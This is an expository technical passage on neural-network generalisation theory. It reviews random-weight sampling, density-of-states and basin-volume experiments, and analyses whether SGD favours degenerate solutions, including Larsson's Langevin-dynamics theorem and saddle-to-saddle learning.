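The studies of λ̂ start from networks that SGD has already trained, so they can't separate the effect of volume from the effect of the training algorithm. Experiments that draw weights at random avoid this problem. Suppose we draw settings of the weights from the distribution normally used to initialise a network, discard every setting that gets a training example wrong, and test the rest on new data. No training algorithm has chosen among the weights, so the remaining settings are typical of all those that fit the training data. If they predict as well as SGD's networks, volume alone can explain generalisation. If SGD's networks do better, training must contribute something too.

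The sampled weight settings that get every training label right are also exact draws from a Bayesian posterior, where the likelihood is one for those settings and zero for all others. The experiment therefore tests Bayesian learning with a finite number of examples, without the infinite-data limit that Watanabe's theorems require.

### Random weights mostly give simple functions

On a finite set of inputs, a network's parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to a list of outputs, and the prior probability P(f) of a function f is the share of random draws that produce its list. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argued that such maps should roughly obey

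P(f) ≤ 2^(−ak + b),

where k estimates the length in bits of the function's shortest description, and a and b are the same for every function. The bound comes from algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of description length. It limits how probable a complex function can be, but it doesn't prove that a particular map favours simple ones, so that has to be measured.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured how likely random weights are to produce functions of different complexity. They studied functions with seven binary inputs and one binary output. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew 100 million random settings of a ten-layer network's weights and estimated each resulting function's complexity, k, by how well a compression method shortened its list of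 128 outputs. The probability of a given function fell roughly as 2^(−k). Since the number of functions with complexity k grows as 2^k, the two effects cancel, and random weights are about equally likely to give any level of complexity. Picking functions directly, with equal probability, almost always gives a complex one.

The cancellation is sensitive to the exponent. If the probability of a given function fell only as 2^(−0.9k), random weights would be about 1,000 times as likely to give a function of complexity 120 as one of complexity 20.

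Mingard and colleagues tested whether the bias towards simple functions matters by weakening it. In networks of tanh neurons, they did this by raising the standard deviation of the initial weights from 1 to 8. The simplest functions are then still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but that isn't enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions. They trained networks with each setting on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. The network with the weaker bias did much worse when the target function was simple, and both did badly when it was complex. A learner that chose uniformly among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

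Larger initial weights also change how SGD behaves, so training could have caused the difference. To check, Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the trained networks from the random draws and the data, without using SGD. The predictions matched the main trends for three targets and several training set sizes. Larger initial weights also worsened test accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but those systems were too big for the same check.

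They also cite a 2021 study, which Skalse co-authored, as evidence that SGD reaches each function about as often as random sampling does. That result is why Skalse prefers the parameter-function map to λ as an explanation. Mingard and colleagues use it only to explain why networks generalise at all, and accept that SGD may add useful biases.

### How much data a function costs

A short counting argument connects prior probability to generalisation. Suppose the true function has prior probability p, and call a function bad if it gets more than a fraction ε of new examples wrong. A bad function fits n random training examples with probability less than e^(−εn). Averaged over training sets, bad functions that fit therefore make up less than e^(−εn) of all random draws. The true function always fits, so fitting draws of any kind make up at least p. The chance that a random fitting network is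 bad is then less than e^(−εn)/p, which is below δ once

n ≥ (log(1/p) + log(1/δ))/ε.

Learning a function with prior probability p = 10⁻⁶ to within 10% error, with 99% confidence, takes about 184 examples. For p = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, it takes about 2,350. The number of weights doesn't appear in the calculation. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) trace this argument to two papers from 2024 and describe random sampling as implicitly choosing from only about 1/p candidate functions.

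In a similar bound, the error is at most roughly log(1/P(S))/n, where P(S) is the probability that a random draw fits the training set S. For this learner, log(1/P(S)) is the free energy, but it never exceeds log(1/p), whereas Watanabe's penalty grows as λ log n. The difference arises because a whole region of weight space gives exactly the right labels. The volume of weights within the permitted error therefore doesn't shrink to zero as that error does, so the exponent for this measure of error is zero.

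Unlike a parameter count, the bound distinguishes true labels from random ones. For 50,000 random labels in ten classes, P(S) averages 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ and the bound on the error is about 2.3. An error rate can't exceed one, so the bound gives no guarantee, as it should for random labels. For true labels it gives a guarantee only if P(S) is large enough, and nobody can compute P(S) for a large image network.

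### Guess-and-check

Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues coined the name "volume hypothesis" and ran the random-sampling experiment, using a procedure they called guess-and-check. They compared randomly sampled and SGD-trained networks in the same range of normalised loss, which is the loss after dividing out the overall scale of the weights. The two groups had similar test accuracy, so the researchers concluded that generalisation comes mainly from the architecture.

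Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and traced the agreement to how Chiang's team had initialised SGD. They used each method to collect 2,000 networks that correctly classified 16 images of the digits 0 and 7.

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess-and-check | 82.8% |
| SGD, with initial weights between −1 and 1 as in Chiang's experiments | 83.6% |
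| SGD, with standard (Kaiming) initialisation | 96.3% |

Initial weights between −1 and 1 are unusually large, so the network's outputs are large too. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, the loss and its gradient are close to zero. SGD then practically stops, leaving the boundary between the classes close to the training images. Standard initialisation, which scales the weights to the size of each layer, avoids this. Standard initialisation makes no difference to guess-and-check, because multiplying a layer of a ReLU network by a positive number changes the size of the outputs but not which class gets the larger output.

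Random weights still did far better than the 50% expected by chance, so volume explains part of the generalisation even with 16 examples. But SGD reduced the error from 17.2% to 3.7%, which it could do only by reaching networks that are rare among those that fit the training data. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess-and-check. These already classified all the training images correctly, but further training improved test accuracy in almost every case.

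Making the networks wider improved SGD's results but hardly changed those of guess-and-check, or the share of random draws that fit. The benefit of width in these experiments therefore came from SGD. Making the networks deeper worsened guess-and-check's results, while SGD's either got worse or stayed about the same, which suggests that the architecture caused the decline. Peleg and Hein don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well with more data.

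These experiments used two classes and at most 32 training images, because the number of guesses needed to fit the training set grows exponentially with its size. A random labelling matches all 32 two-class labels about once in 4.3 billion attempts, and would match 600 ten-class labels once in 10⁶⁰⁰. Random networks have better odds than random labellings, but still far too low to fit the 600 labels by guessing.

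### Counting networks that are too rare to guess

Physicists have a way to measure how common such rare states are. The Wang–Landau algorithm, published in 2001, estimates the density of states, which is the number of states of a system at each energy. Pakman and colleagues applied it to networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, with training and test scores in place of energy. They estimated g(A, Q), the number of weight settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly:

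1. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every pair of scores, and set a factor f to e, about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new scores.
3. Accept the flip with probability g(old scores)/g(new scores), or always if this ratio is above one.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair of scores by f, whether or not the flip was accepted.
5. When the walk has visited every pair about equally often, replace f with its square root and restart the count of visits.
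6. Stop when the logarithm of f is below 2⁻¹⁷.

Step 4 makes the walk less likely to return to scores it has visited often. Common scores therefore acquire large estimates, and the visits even out when the estimates are proportional to the true numbers. If one pair of scores is 10⁵⁰ times as common as another, the walk can estimate this ratio without 10⁵⁰ guesses. Among settings that fit every training image, the test score with the largest g is approximately the score that guess-and-check would give.

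Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, had already used versions of the algorithm for continuous weights. Their paper appeared in a journal in 2026. They restricted each weight to a fixed range to keep the total volume finite, and measured volume as a function of training loss and test performance. Four of their tasks were:

- classifying points on two spirals, with 40 training points and networks of 116 weights or more
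- predicting house prices, with 730 training houses and 6,661 weights
- recognising MNIST digits, with 250 training images and 362 weights
- predicting an electronic property of polymers, with about 450 training examples and 38,501 adjustable weights on top of a frozen language model.

At the same low training loss, the most common test performance among randomly sampled weights was generally better than SGD's on the first three tasks, and slightly better or about equal on the fourth. This favours the volume hypothesis, which doesn't require typical weights to outperform trained ones. However, the advantage shrank as networks got wider. On a regression task with 250 training points, it had disappeared at a width of 1,000, where the network had more than a million weights.

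Pakman and colleagues suggested that the amount of data explains why Yang's results differ from Peleg and Hein's. They tested three architectures on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, using 30, 300 and 600 training images. The largest search took 645 hours. For their base model, with 75,958 weights, the MNIST test accuracies were:

| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent on the full training set | SGD with small batches |
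|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

The gap between random sampling and gradient descent fell from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5, but gradient-based training was ahead for every architecture, dataset and training-set size. Between 300 and 600 images, the gap to SGD grew in three of the six combinations of dataset and architecture, though only by about one point.

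The accuracy gap must narrow somewhat as both methods approach 100%. Random sampling makes 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent with 30 MNIST images and 2.2 times as many with 600. Compared with small-batch SGD, the ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.4. So whether random sampling is catching up on MNIST depends on the training method and on whether we compare accuracies by their difference or error rates by their ratio.

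Data size also can't fully explain the disagreement. Yang and colleagues found an advantage for typical weights with 40 spiral points and with 250 MNIST images, but Pakman and colleagues found that gradient descent did much better with 300 MNIST images. Network size might contribute, since Yang's MNIST network had only 362 weights, and both Yang's results and Peleg and Hein's suggest that width helps trained networks more than random ones. Another difference is that Yang's team compared networks at equal training loss, while the other two teams compared networks that classified every training example correctly.

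Pakman's results come from networks with binary weights, which limits what they imply for ordinary networks. They also can't test singular learning theory's exponent, because such a network has finitely many weight settings and so no continuous volume that shrinks towards zero around a solution.

### The density of states in grokking

Density-of-states experiments can also show whether memorising or generalising solutions have more volume in networks that grok. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, measured this for a one-layer transformer on three arithmetic tasks modulo 67, training on half of the possible pairs. For x + y and x² + y, most of the volume at low training loss belonged to weights that generalised. Training with AdamW, a common variant of SGD, first reached low-loss weights that were far from these typical ones and had poor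 test accuracy, and only later moved towards the typical ones. For the third task, x³ + xy² + y, which the network never learned in training, the typical low-loss weights didn't generalise either.

At low training loss, the volume didn't dip between memorising and generalising weights. Zhang and colleagues concluded that grokking has no free energy barrier, and so is not the kind of phase transition that Rubin and colleagues had described. They compare grokking to the slow relaxation of glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to settle. But their map has only two coordinates, training loss and test accuracy. Two large regions of weight space could be joined only by narrow passages even if the total volume rises smoothly with accuracy, so a barrier could exist without showing on the map. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Rubin's team studied different networks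 and data.

A follow-up paper, *The Grokked Illusion* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026), compared a typical high-volume network with one trained with AdamW. Both had the same overall weight size and perfect test accuracy on x + y. After further training to memorise 500 random examples, the high-volume network still scored about 95% on the original test, and the AdamW network about 75%. The experiment ran the further training ten times, but used only one starting network of each kind.

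The high-volume network's weight matrices also had much higher effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions a matrix uses substantially. One attention matrix had an effective rank of 97, against 2 in the AdamW network. This is consistent with the exact results for linear networks, where low-rank targets can have smaller λ, because those results concern the rank of the whole function. If a function leaves many weights free, a random draw will fill them with arbitrary values, and the individual matrices will have high rank even when the function is simple.

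### The volume around one solution

Guess-and-check and density-of-states experiments measure the total volume of weights with a given performance, wherever those weights lie. Other researchers start from one trained network and measure the volume of its basin, the surrounding region where the loss or the behaviour stays nearly the same. The total volume can be large even when each basin is small. A million separate basins, each with a volume of 10⁻⁵⁰, have 100 times the total volume of a single basin of 10⁻⁴⁶, although each is 10,000 times smaller. The learning coefficient λ gives only the rate at which a basin's volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens.

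Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, defined a basin by how closely predictions match those of the trained network, usually allowing an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of up to 0.01. They weighted the basin's volume by the initialisation distribution to get the probability that a random initialisation lands in it. They counted only weights that a straight line from the trained network can reach without leaving the basin.

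The simplest estimator picks random directions, finds the distance r to the edge of the basin in each, and averages r^d, where d is the number of weights. In high dimensions this average depends almost entirely on the longest distances. With a million weights, a direction in which the edge is 1% farther away contributes about 10⁴³²¹ times as much. A sample of ordinary size will almost certainly miss the directions with the longest distances, so the estimate is usually far too low. Scherlis and Belrose reduced the problem by sampling flatter directions more often, using information that the Adam optimiser already stores. They treat larger estimates as more accurate because an estimator that is correct on average and never negative can rarely be far too high.

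Scherlis and Belrose estimated a probability of one in 10^(360,000,000) for Pythia 31M, which has about 31 million weights. That is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits that computers commonly use to store a weight. The estimate may still be far too low, or the trained weights may lie where the initialisation distribution has little probability. They say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth.

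Comparisons between networks are more informative. One experiment compared two image networks trained on CIFAR-10, one of which was "poisoned" by also rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned network generalised worse and ended with the smaller basin, but it had the larger basin for much of training. The order reversed only at about step 30,000, when the poisoned network's validation performance also fell clearly behind. In Pythia 31M, the basin shrank steadily during training, much as λ̂ usually rises while a network learns.

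Scherlis and Belrose also varied the tolerance. Over most of the range, the estimated volume grew roughly as the tolerance to the power d/2, as it would for a regular model. Taken at face value, this means the image networks differ in the constant c of the volume law and not in λ. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that their measure of behaviour or the Gaussian weighting hides the degeneracy. The sampling could hide it too. Most random directions include some steep component, so r grows as the square root of the tolerance even if many other directions are flat. The volume estimate scales as r^d, which then gives an exponent of d/2.

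### More data, smaller basins

The amount of training data complicates the link between large basins and good generalisation. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on different amounts of data and measured each network's basin using the loss on the same small training set. The basin is the region, again reachable along straight lines, where that loss stays below 0.1.

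On MNIST, a network trained on 60 images reached 67.5% test accuracy, and one trained on all 60,000 reached 97.7%. Both fit the 60 images, so the small dataset has more accurate solutions than the one found by training on it, but the less accurate network had the larger basin. The same pattern held on CIFAR-10 and two other image collections, at every dataset size tested.

This contradicts the claim that networks in larger basins always generalise better, but it supports the claim that training tends to find large basins. Small basins also include many bad solutions. When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled images to the training data, the trained networks had much smaller basins on the original images. This usually happened even when the added images were only about 3% of the data. With 60 images, the training loss does not distinguish the few excellent small basins from the many poor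 ones. More images rule out the large basins whose networks generalise badly, and training then finds solutions whose basins were relatively small with fewer images.

A basin's volume almost always shrinks when the loss includes more examples. On MNIST, the longest distance to the edge was roughly proportional to the number of training images to the power −0.18. With 1,000 times more data, that distance falls to about 28%, which in a network of 100,000 weights would reduce the volume by a factor of about 10⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰. This differs from the shrinkage that λ describes, because the tolerance stays at 0.1 and the loss itself changes.

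Basin volumes can therefore be meaningfully compared only between networks with the same architecture, measured on the same data at the same tolerance. Even then, volume is a useful guide to accuracy mainly when the networks were also trained on the same data. It doesn't show which network generalises better when their training sets differ in size. Among networks with the same architecture and training data, Fan and colleagues found that smaller batches gave larger basins and better accuracy. So did sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have low loss.

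Two tasks, classifying points on a spiral and addition modulo 97, did not always follow this pattern. With enough data, the trained network sometimes had a smaller basin than networks trained on more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small basins may together have the largest volume. On both tasks, differences between random seeds were about as large as differences between dataset sizes, so the measurements can't show whether this is true.

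Basins also shrank steadily during grokking on the modular task, while test accuracy rose and training loss hardly changed. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that generalising weights have the larger total volume, if there are many generalising basins or the straight-line measure misses much of each one. It is harder to reconcile with Cullen and colleagues' measurements, in which λ̂ fell as networks grokked, although at a fixed tolerance a smaller constant c can outweigh the effect of a smaller λ on volume. The basin-volume and λ̂ experiments used different networks and moduli, and nobody has measured both quantities during the same grokking run.

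## Whether gradient descent moves towards degenerate solutions

Unlike a Bayesian posterior, SGD follows a single path from its starting point, so a large region of good weights helps only if that path can reach it. For example, the loss w²(w − 1)⁴ has a local maximum at w = 1/3, between the zero-loss solutions at w = 0 (λ = 1/2) and w = 1 (λ = 1/4). Gradient descent with small steps ends at w = 0 from any start below 1/3 and at w = 1 from any start above it. If the starting points are spread evenly between −1 and 2, 44% of runs end at w = 0, however many training examples there are. A Bayesian learner with the same distribution as its prior puts only about 9% of its posterior near w = 0 at 10,000 examples.

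SGD can favour the more degenerate solution only if it can cross the region of higher loss between it and the less degenerate one, or go around that region along a path where the loss stays low. The noise from random batches might help with either.

### SGD as an approximate posterior sampler

Adding Gaussian noise of the right size to every step turns SGD into SGLD, whose long-run distribution is a posterior. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) derives this posterior for a two-layer network. At temperature T, which sets the size of the noise, SGLD samples from the posterior of a model whose outputs have noise variance T/2 and whose weights have prior variance T/γ, where γ is the strength of weight decay.

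Ordinary SGD is noisy too, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), Mandt, Hoffman and Blei argued that SGD with a constant learning rate settles into a stationary distribution, and that this distribution approximates a posterior under suitable settings.

For a single weight w with loss ½hw², stochastic gradient descent can produce the same spread as the Bayesian posterior. Suppose the batch adds a random error of variance σ² to each gradient. With a small learning rate η, the weight spreads around zero with a variance of about ησ²/(2h). The posterior from n examples has variance 1/(nh), so the two variances match when η = 2/(nσ²). With many weights, the same η works for all of them if the loss is a quadratic bowl and the noise is equally strong in every direction.

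Neither condition holds for neural networks. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) cites evidence that batch noise is strongest in the directions where the loss is most curved. If σ² is proportional to h, the variance ησ²/(2h) is the same in every direction. The posterior is ten times as wide along a direction with curvature 0.01 as along one with curvature 1, but the distribution of SGD's weights would be equally wide along both. In an exactly flat direction this kind of noise vanishes, so it can't spread the weights along the flat set as a posterior does. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that SGD can get stuck along a degenerate direction for reasons that don't affect a Bayesian learner. The weights can also settle into circulating around a critical point, which they wouldn't do at equilibrium.

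For squared error, the noise in SGD can disappear. Each example's gradient is the error on that example times the slope of the network's output with respect to the weights. Once the network fits every training example exactly, all these gradients are zero, so SGD stops at the first such solution it reaches.

The shape of the noise is also uncertain. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, describes evidence that very large gradient errors are more common than a Gaussian distribution would predict, though the cause is still debated. In language models, the cause may be that a few words are very common and most are rare. The review concludes that training doesn't generally resemble a physical system relaxing towards thermal equilibrium.

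Even with ideal noise, SGD might take too long to reach equilibrium. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, cite an estimate that moving from one basin to another takes at least about e^(1/η) steps. At η = 0.01 this is about 10⁴³, if the unspecified constants are one. Cullen and colleagues therefore treat which basin has more posterior probability and when SGD moves there as separate questions, and use λ only for the first.

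Posterior calculations can still predict the result of ordinary training. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) analysed a one-layer attention network that must output the previous token at every position, and calculated which attention pattern the posterior favours for each number of training sequences. With softmax attention, the standard kind, the favoured pattern jumps at about 300 sequences from spreading attention widely to copying the previous token. The jump appeared both in posterior sampling and in training with Adam. But in the toy model of superposition, SGD never made the clearest Bayesian transition, from the 5-gon to the 6-gon. Agreement between the posterior and training in one small network is therefore weak evidence that they agree in others.

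### Drift along a valley of perfect solutions

If the perfect solutions form a connected valley, SGD can move between them without crossing a hill. Li and colleagues studied how noise moves the weights in such a valley when the learning rate η is very small. The weights bounce from side to side across the valley, and this motion settles into a steady pattern within about 1/η steps. The bouncing also pushes the weights slowly along the valley floor. At a distance u from the floor, the loss is about ½hu², where h is the curvature across the valley, so the average loss is lower where h is smaller. The gradient therefore pushes the weights towards smaller h.

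This push moves the weights by an amount proportional to η² per step, so it takes about 1/η² steps to have a substantial effect. At η = 0.01 that is about 10,000 steps, far fewer than the estimate for changing basins.

Where the weights drift depends on the noise. If the noise is equally strong in every direction (isotropic noise), the drift lowers the sum of the logarithms of the non-zero curvatures, and the weights also wander randomly along the valley. If the noise comes from randomly raising or lowering each training label by a fixed amount at every step (label noise), the drift lowers the sum of the curvatures, and the weights do not wander randomly.

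In the model f(x) = abx with a true slope of one, label noise moves the weights along the hyperbola ab = 1 from (10, 0.1) towards (1, 1). The curvature falls from about 100 to 2, but λ is 1/2 at both points. λ is also constant in every case covered by Li and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem assumes that the zero-loss set is smooth and that the Hessian has the same rank M everywhere on it, which makes λ equal to M/2 at every point. The drift they describe can therefore change the constant c in the volume law, but not λ.

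Minimising the sum of the curvatures can still improve generalisation. One example is a linear model with d coefficients, each written as u² − v², where the true function has only κ non-zero coefficients. With inputs of ±1, the sum of the curvatures is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Minimising it also minimises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which favours solutions with many zeros. SGD with label noise provably needs a number of examples proportional to κ log d, from almost any starting point, while gradient descent that starts from very large weights needs a number proportional to d. If d = 10,000 and κ = 10, then κ log d is about 92. With 1,000 examples, gradient descent from very large weights still has an expected error of at least 90% of the error from predicting zero everywhere.

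### Larsson's theorem on degenerate solutions

In August 2026 Martin Larsson, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, removed the assumption that the zero-loss set is smooth. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, considers weights that follow

dX = −β∇V(X) dt + √2 dB,

where V is the loss, B is random motion of equal strength in every direction, and β is large. This equation approximates SGLD, or SGD with isotropic noise, at a learning rate of 1/β.

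Take the loss x₁⁴x₂², which is zero on both axes. Near a point on the x₁-axis, the loss rises as x₂², so λ = 1/2. Near a point on the x₂-axis it rises as x₁⁴, so λ = 1/4. Suppose the weights start on the less degenerate x₁-axis, at x₁ = 1. The motion then has two parts:

1. The weight x₂ fluctuates quickly around zero. While x₁ hardly changes, x₂ has a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/(2βx₁⁴), so the average of βV is 1/2.
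2. The force on x₁ is −β times the derivative of V with respect to x₁, which equals −4βV/x₁. Replacing βV with its average gives −2/x₁.

The weight x₁ therefore moves randomly, with a pull of 2/x₁ towards the crossing. The pull grows from 2 at x₁ = 1 to 20 at 0.1 and 200 at 0.01. Volume explains this pull, because the strip of low-loss weights around the x₁-axis has a width proportional to 1/x₁² and so widens towards the crossing.

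| Position | Loss nearby | λ | Pull towards the crossing | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁-axis | rises as x₂² | 1/2 | 2/x₁ | moves onto the x₂-axis and never returns |
| x₂-axis | rises as x₁⁴ | 1/4 | 1/(2x₂) | continues along the x₂-axis |

The pull along the x₁-axis is too strong for the weights to leave the crossing once they reach it. The pull along the x₂-axis is weaker, so random motion can carry the weights away from the crossing. For weights that start at x₁ = 1, the limiting equation gives an average time of 1/2 to reach the crossing, or about 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

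For the loss x₁²x₂², both axes have λ = 1/2, and the point where they cross has a higher multiplicity m. The weights move along their axis until they reach this point and stop there.

These descriptions are heuristic, even for two weights. They assume that x₂ settles much faster than x₁ moves, and this assumption fails close to the crossing for any finite β. At β = 100 and x₁ = 0.3, for example, x₂ would already have a typical size of 0.8.

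Larsson's theorem covers any non-negative analytic loss and groups the perfect solutions by their values of λ and m. The Dirichlet form of the process, an integral that measures how much functions of the weights vary, determines its random motion. Larsson proves that, as β grows, this form, suitably rescaled, converges to a limiting form for each group. Each limiting form describes a continuous random process that moves among the solutions in that group. Within the region studied, this process can leave its group only by reaching a more degenerate solution.

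Larsson doesn't prove that the original process converges to these limits, or that the processes for different groups join into one. He also doesn't prove in general that the pull is strong enough to trap the weights. His work suggests that the weights move to increasingly degenerate solutions and end at the most degenerate ones they can reach without leaving the zero-loss set. In the example of w²(w − 1)⁴, weights at w = 0 would stay there, because no zero-loss path leads to w = 1.

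The result has four further limits:

- **Isotropic noise.** SGLD has this noise by design, but batch noise in ordinary SGD depends on position and direction. The proof doesn't extend directly to label noise.
- **An analytic loss.** Networks with ReLU neurons would need a separate theory.
- **A start at zero loss.** The theorem doesn't describe how training first reaches a perfect solution. Larsson notes that it also applies to connected sets of local minima, but not yet to sets of nearly optimal weights.
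- **The empirical loss.** V is the loss on a fixed training set, whereas Watanabe's λ belongs to the population loss.

The last limit matters most for generalisation. For a network with one output and more weights than training examples, trained with squared error, the empirical loss has λ = n/2 at any perfect fit where the gradients of the outputs on the n examples are linearly independent. This holds whether the labels are true or random. Larsson's mechanism can therefore favour one perfect fit over another by λ only if the gradients are linearly dependent at some perfect fit.

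A fall in λ can also leave a model's predictions unchanged. The model f(x) = x₁²x₂x, with parameters x₁ and x₂, has a loss proportional to x₁⁴x₂² when the true function is zero. Every point on both axes computes the zero function, so moving from the x₁-axis to the x₂-axis halves λ without affecting the test error. Larsson's result is the most direct theoretical support for the claim that noisy training moves towards a smaller λ, but it doesn't show that this movement improves a single network's predictions.

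### Diffusion on a fractal landscape

Under plain random motion, the distance from the starting point grows as the square root of time. In the experiments in *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025), ordinary SGD often moves away from its starting point faster than this early in training and more slowly later. Hennick and De Baerdemacker compare the later stage to diffusion through a porous material, where dead ends and narrow passages slow a particle down.

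Their model treats λ as the fractal dimension of the material. The spectral dimension, d_s, measures how fast the volume visited by SGD grows. The distance SGD has travelled by time t should then be proportional to t^(d_s/(2λ)). Treating λ as a fractal dimension is a modelling assumption, because a fractal dimension normally describes how volume grows with distance, while λ describes how volume grows with permitted loss.

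This model has a steady state proportional to e^(−γL/D), where L is the loss, γ is a constant and D measures how freely the weights diffuse. D depends on λ, d_s and a length scale ξ that the researcher chooses. The formula resembles a Bayesian posterior at a temperature that depends on the local λ. SGD would then favour much the same solutions as a Bayesian learner, adjusted for how easily SGD can reach them.

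They tested the predicted movement on fully connected networks trained on MNIST, larger image networks and small language models. A power law in the number of steps usually fitted the distances well. For three language models, the exponents were 0.32, 0.33 and 0.49, compared with 0.5 for plain random motion. For three image networks, they were 0.004 or less, so 1,000 times more steps would increase the distance by at most about 3%.

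The measurements also agree with the model's prediction that d_s is at most λ, but this confirms only that the weights moved more slowly than in plain random motion, not that λ controls their movement. Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculated d_s by multiplying the fitted exponent by 2λ̂, so d_s is below λ̂ whenever the exponent is below 1/2, whatever λ̂ is. Better evidence comes from MNIST, where the average λ̂ correlated strongly with the total distance the weights travelled when batches were large and learning rates low.

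To test the steady state, they trained many identical networks to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. They sorted the solutions into clusters and compared how often SGD and SGLD reached each one. SGD strongly preferred one cluster, and its solutions tended to have low λ̂. After they adjusted the SGD frequencies with their formula, the two sets of frequencies matched closely (Kullback–Leibler divergence 0.009). However, they had chosen ξ to make the theory fit the SGD results, and they compared the frequencies on only one small task. The derivation also assumes large batches and an approximate steady state, which may not exist, and it doesn't cover adaptive methods such as Adam.

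### Biases of gradient descent itself

Another explanation is that gradient descent itself tends towards some solutions over others, even without noise and even if those solutions don't occupy a large volume. In 2018 Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved the best-known example, for linear classifiers that can separate two classes perfectly. Suppose the only training points are −1 in one class and 3 in the other. Any boundary between them classifies both correctly, but gradient descent on the logistic loss moves the boundary towards 1, as far as possible from both points.

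This happens because the logistic loss never quite reaches zero, so the weights keep growing. An example's influence on the gradient shrinks exponentially as the classifier becomes more confident about it. An example with an output of 10 has about 22,000 times as much influence as one twice as far from the boundary, with an output of 20. The nearest examples therefore determine the final direction of the weights, which maximises the margin between the classes. In 2019, Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li extended the result to a class of neural networks that includes ReLU networks without biases, although the final direction for these networks may not have the largest possible margin. In all these cases the loss has no minimum at finite weights, so there is no final solution at which to define λ.

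Large learning rates also favour flatter minima, because gradient descent overshoots a minimum by more and more if the curvature there is above 2/η. In the abx model with η = 0.1, this limit is 20, so gradient descent can't settle at (10, 0.1), where the curvature is about 100, but it can settle at (1, 1), where it is 2. According to the University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions*, a 2026 paper by Lawrence Wang and Stephen Roberts found that the directions of greatest curvature rotate during such instabilities, and that this guides the weights towards flatter regions. As with label noise, the abx weights can move to a flatter point without any change in λ.

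### Learning from saddle to saddle

The size of the initial weights matters as well. In the abx model with a true slope s, the gradient is zero at the origin even though the loss there is not at its minimum. The origin is a saddle, and weights that start near it move slowly at first. If a and b start equal, gradient descent in continuous time gives their product p = ab the equation

dp/dt = 2p(s − p).

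When p is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s. As p approaches s, the growth stops.

Levine describes how Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli found the same equation in linear networks with many inputs and outputs. They assumed uncorrelated inputs with variance one and initial weights aligned with the singular vectors of the target matrix. Each singular value s then has its own coefficient a, which the network learns independently:

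τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Here τ sets the unit of time. If the coefficient starts at a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ)).

The table gives the timing for τ = 1 and a₀ = 10⁻⁶.

| Singular value s | Time to reach half of s | Time from 10% to 90% of s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 4.4 |
| 0.25 | 24.9 | 8.8 |

The network learns the largest singular value first, while the others remain close to zero. The loss plateaus while the weights are near a saddle, drops as the network learns one value, then plateaus again. At each plateau the network computes a matrix of low rank, and the rank rises by one at each drop. Making a₀ 1,000 times smaller delays learning a singular value s by only 3.5/s units of time.

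This bias towards low rank doesn't depend on λ. It appears even in the linear network with eight hidden units, where λ is the same for targets of every rank.

Similar effects occur in networks with activation functions. Levine cites a proof that two-layer networks also learn in stages when the target depends on only a few of the inputs. The waiting time before each stage depends on how many new inputs the network must combine at once. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) shows that while the weights are small, a simpler function approximately governs their motion. This function depends on the data but not on the number of neurons. This result is enough to prove a simplicity bias without special assumptions about the data, though it doesn't identify the features the network learns.

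### Whether good generalisation needs gradient descent

If these biases matter, gradient descent should generalise in some cases where randomly sampled weights don't. Guess-and-check experiments suggest that it does, and *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) proves it for a model that uses a product of several weight matrices to recover a low-rank matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries. The paper measures the error on directions about which the training data give no direct information, so a learner can do well only by preferring low-rank matrices.

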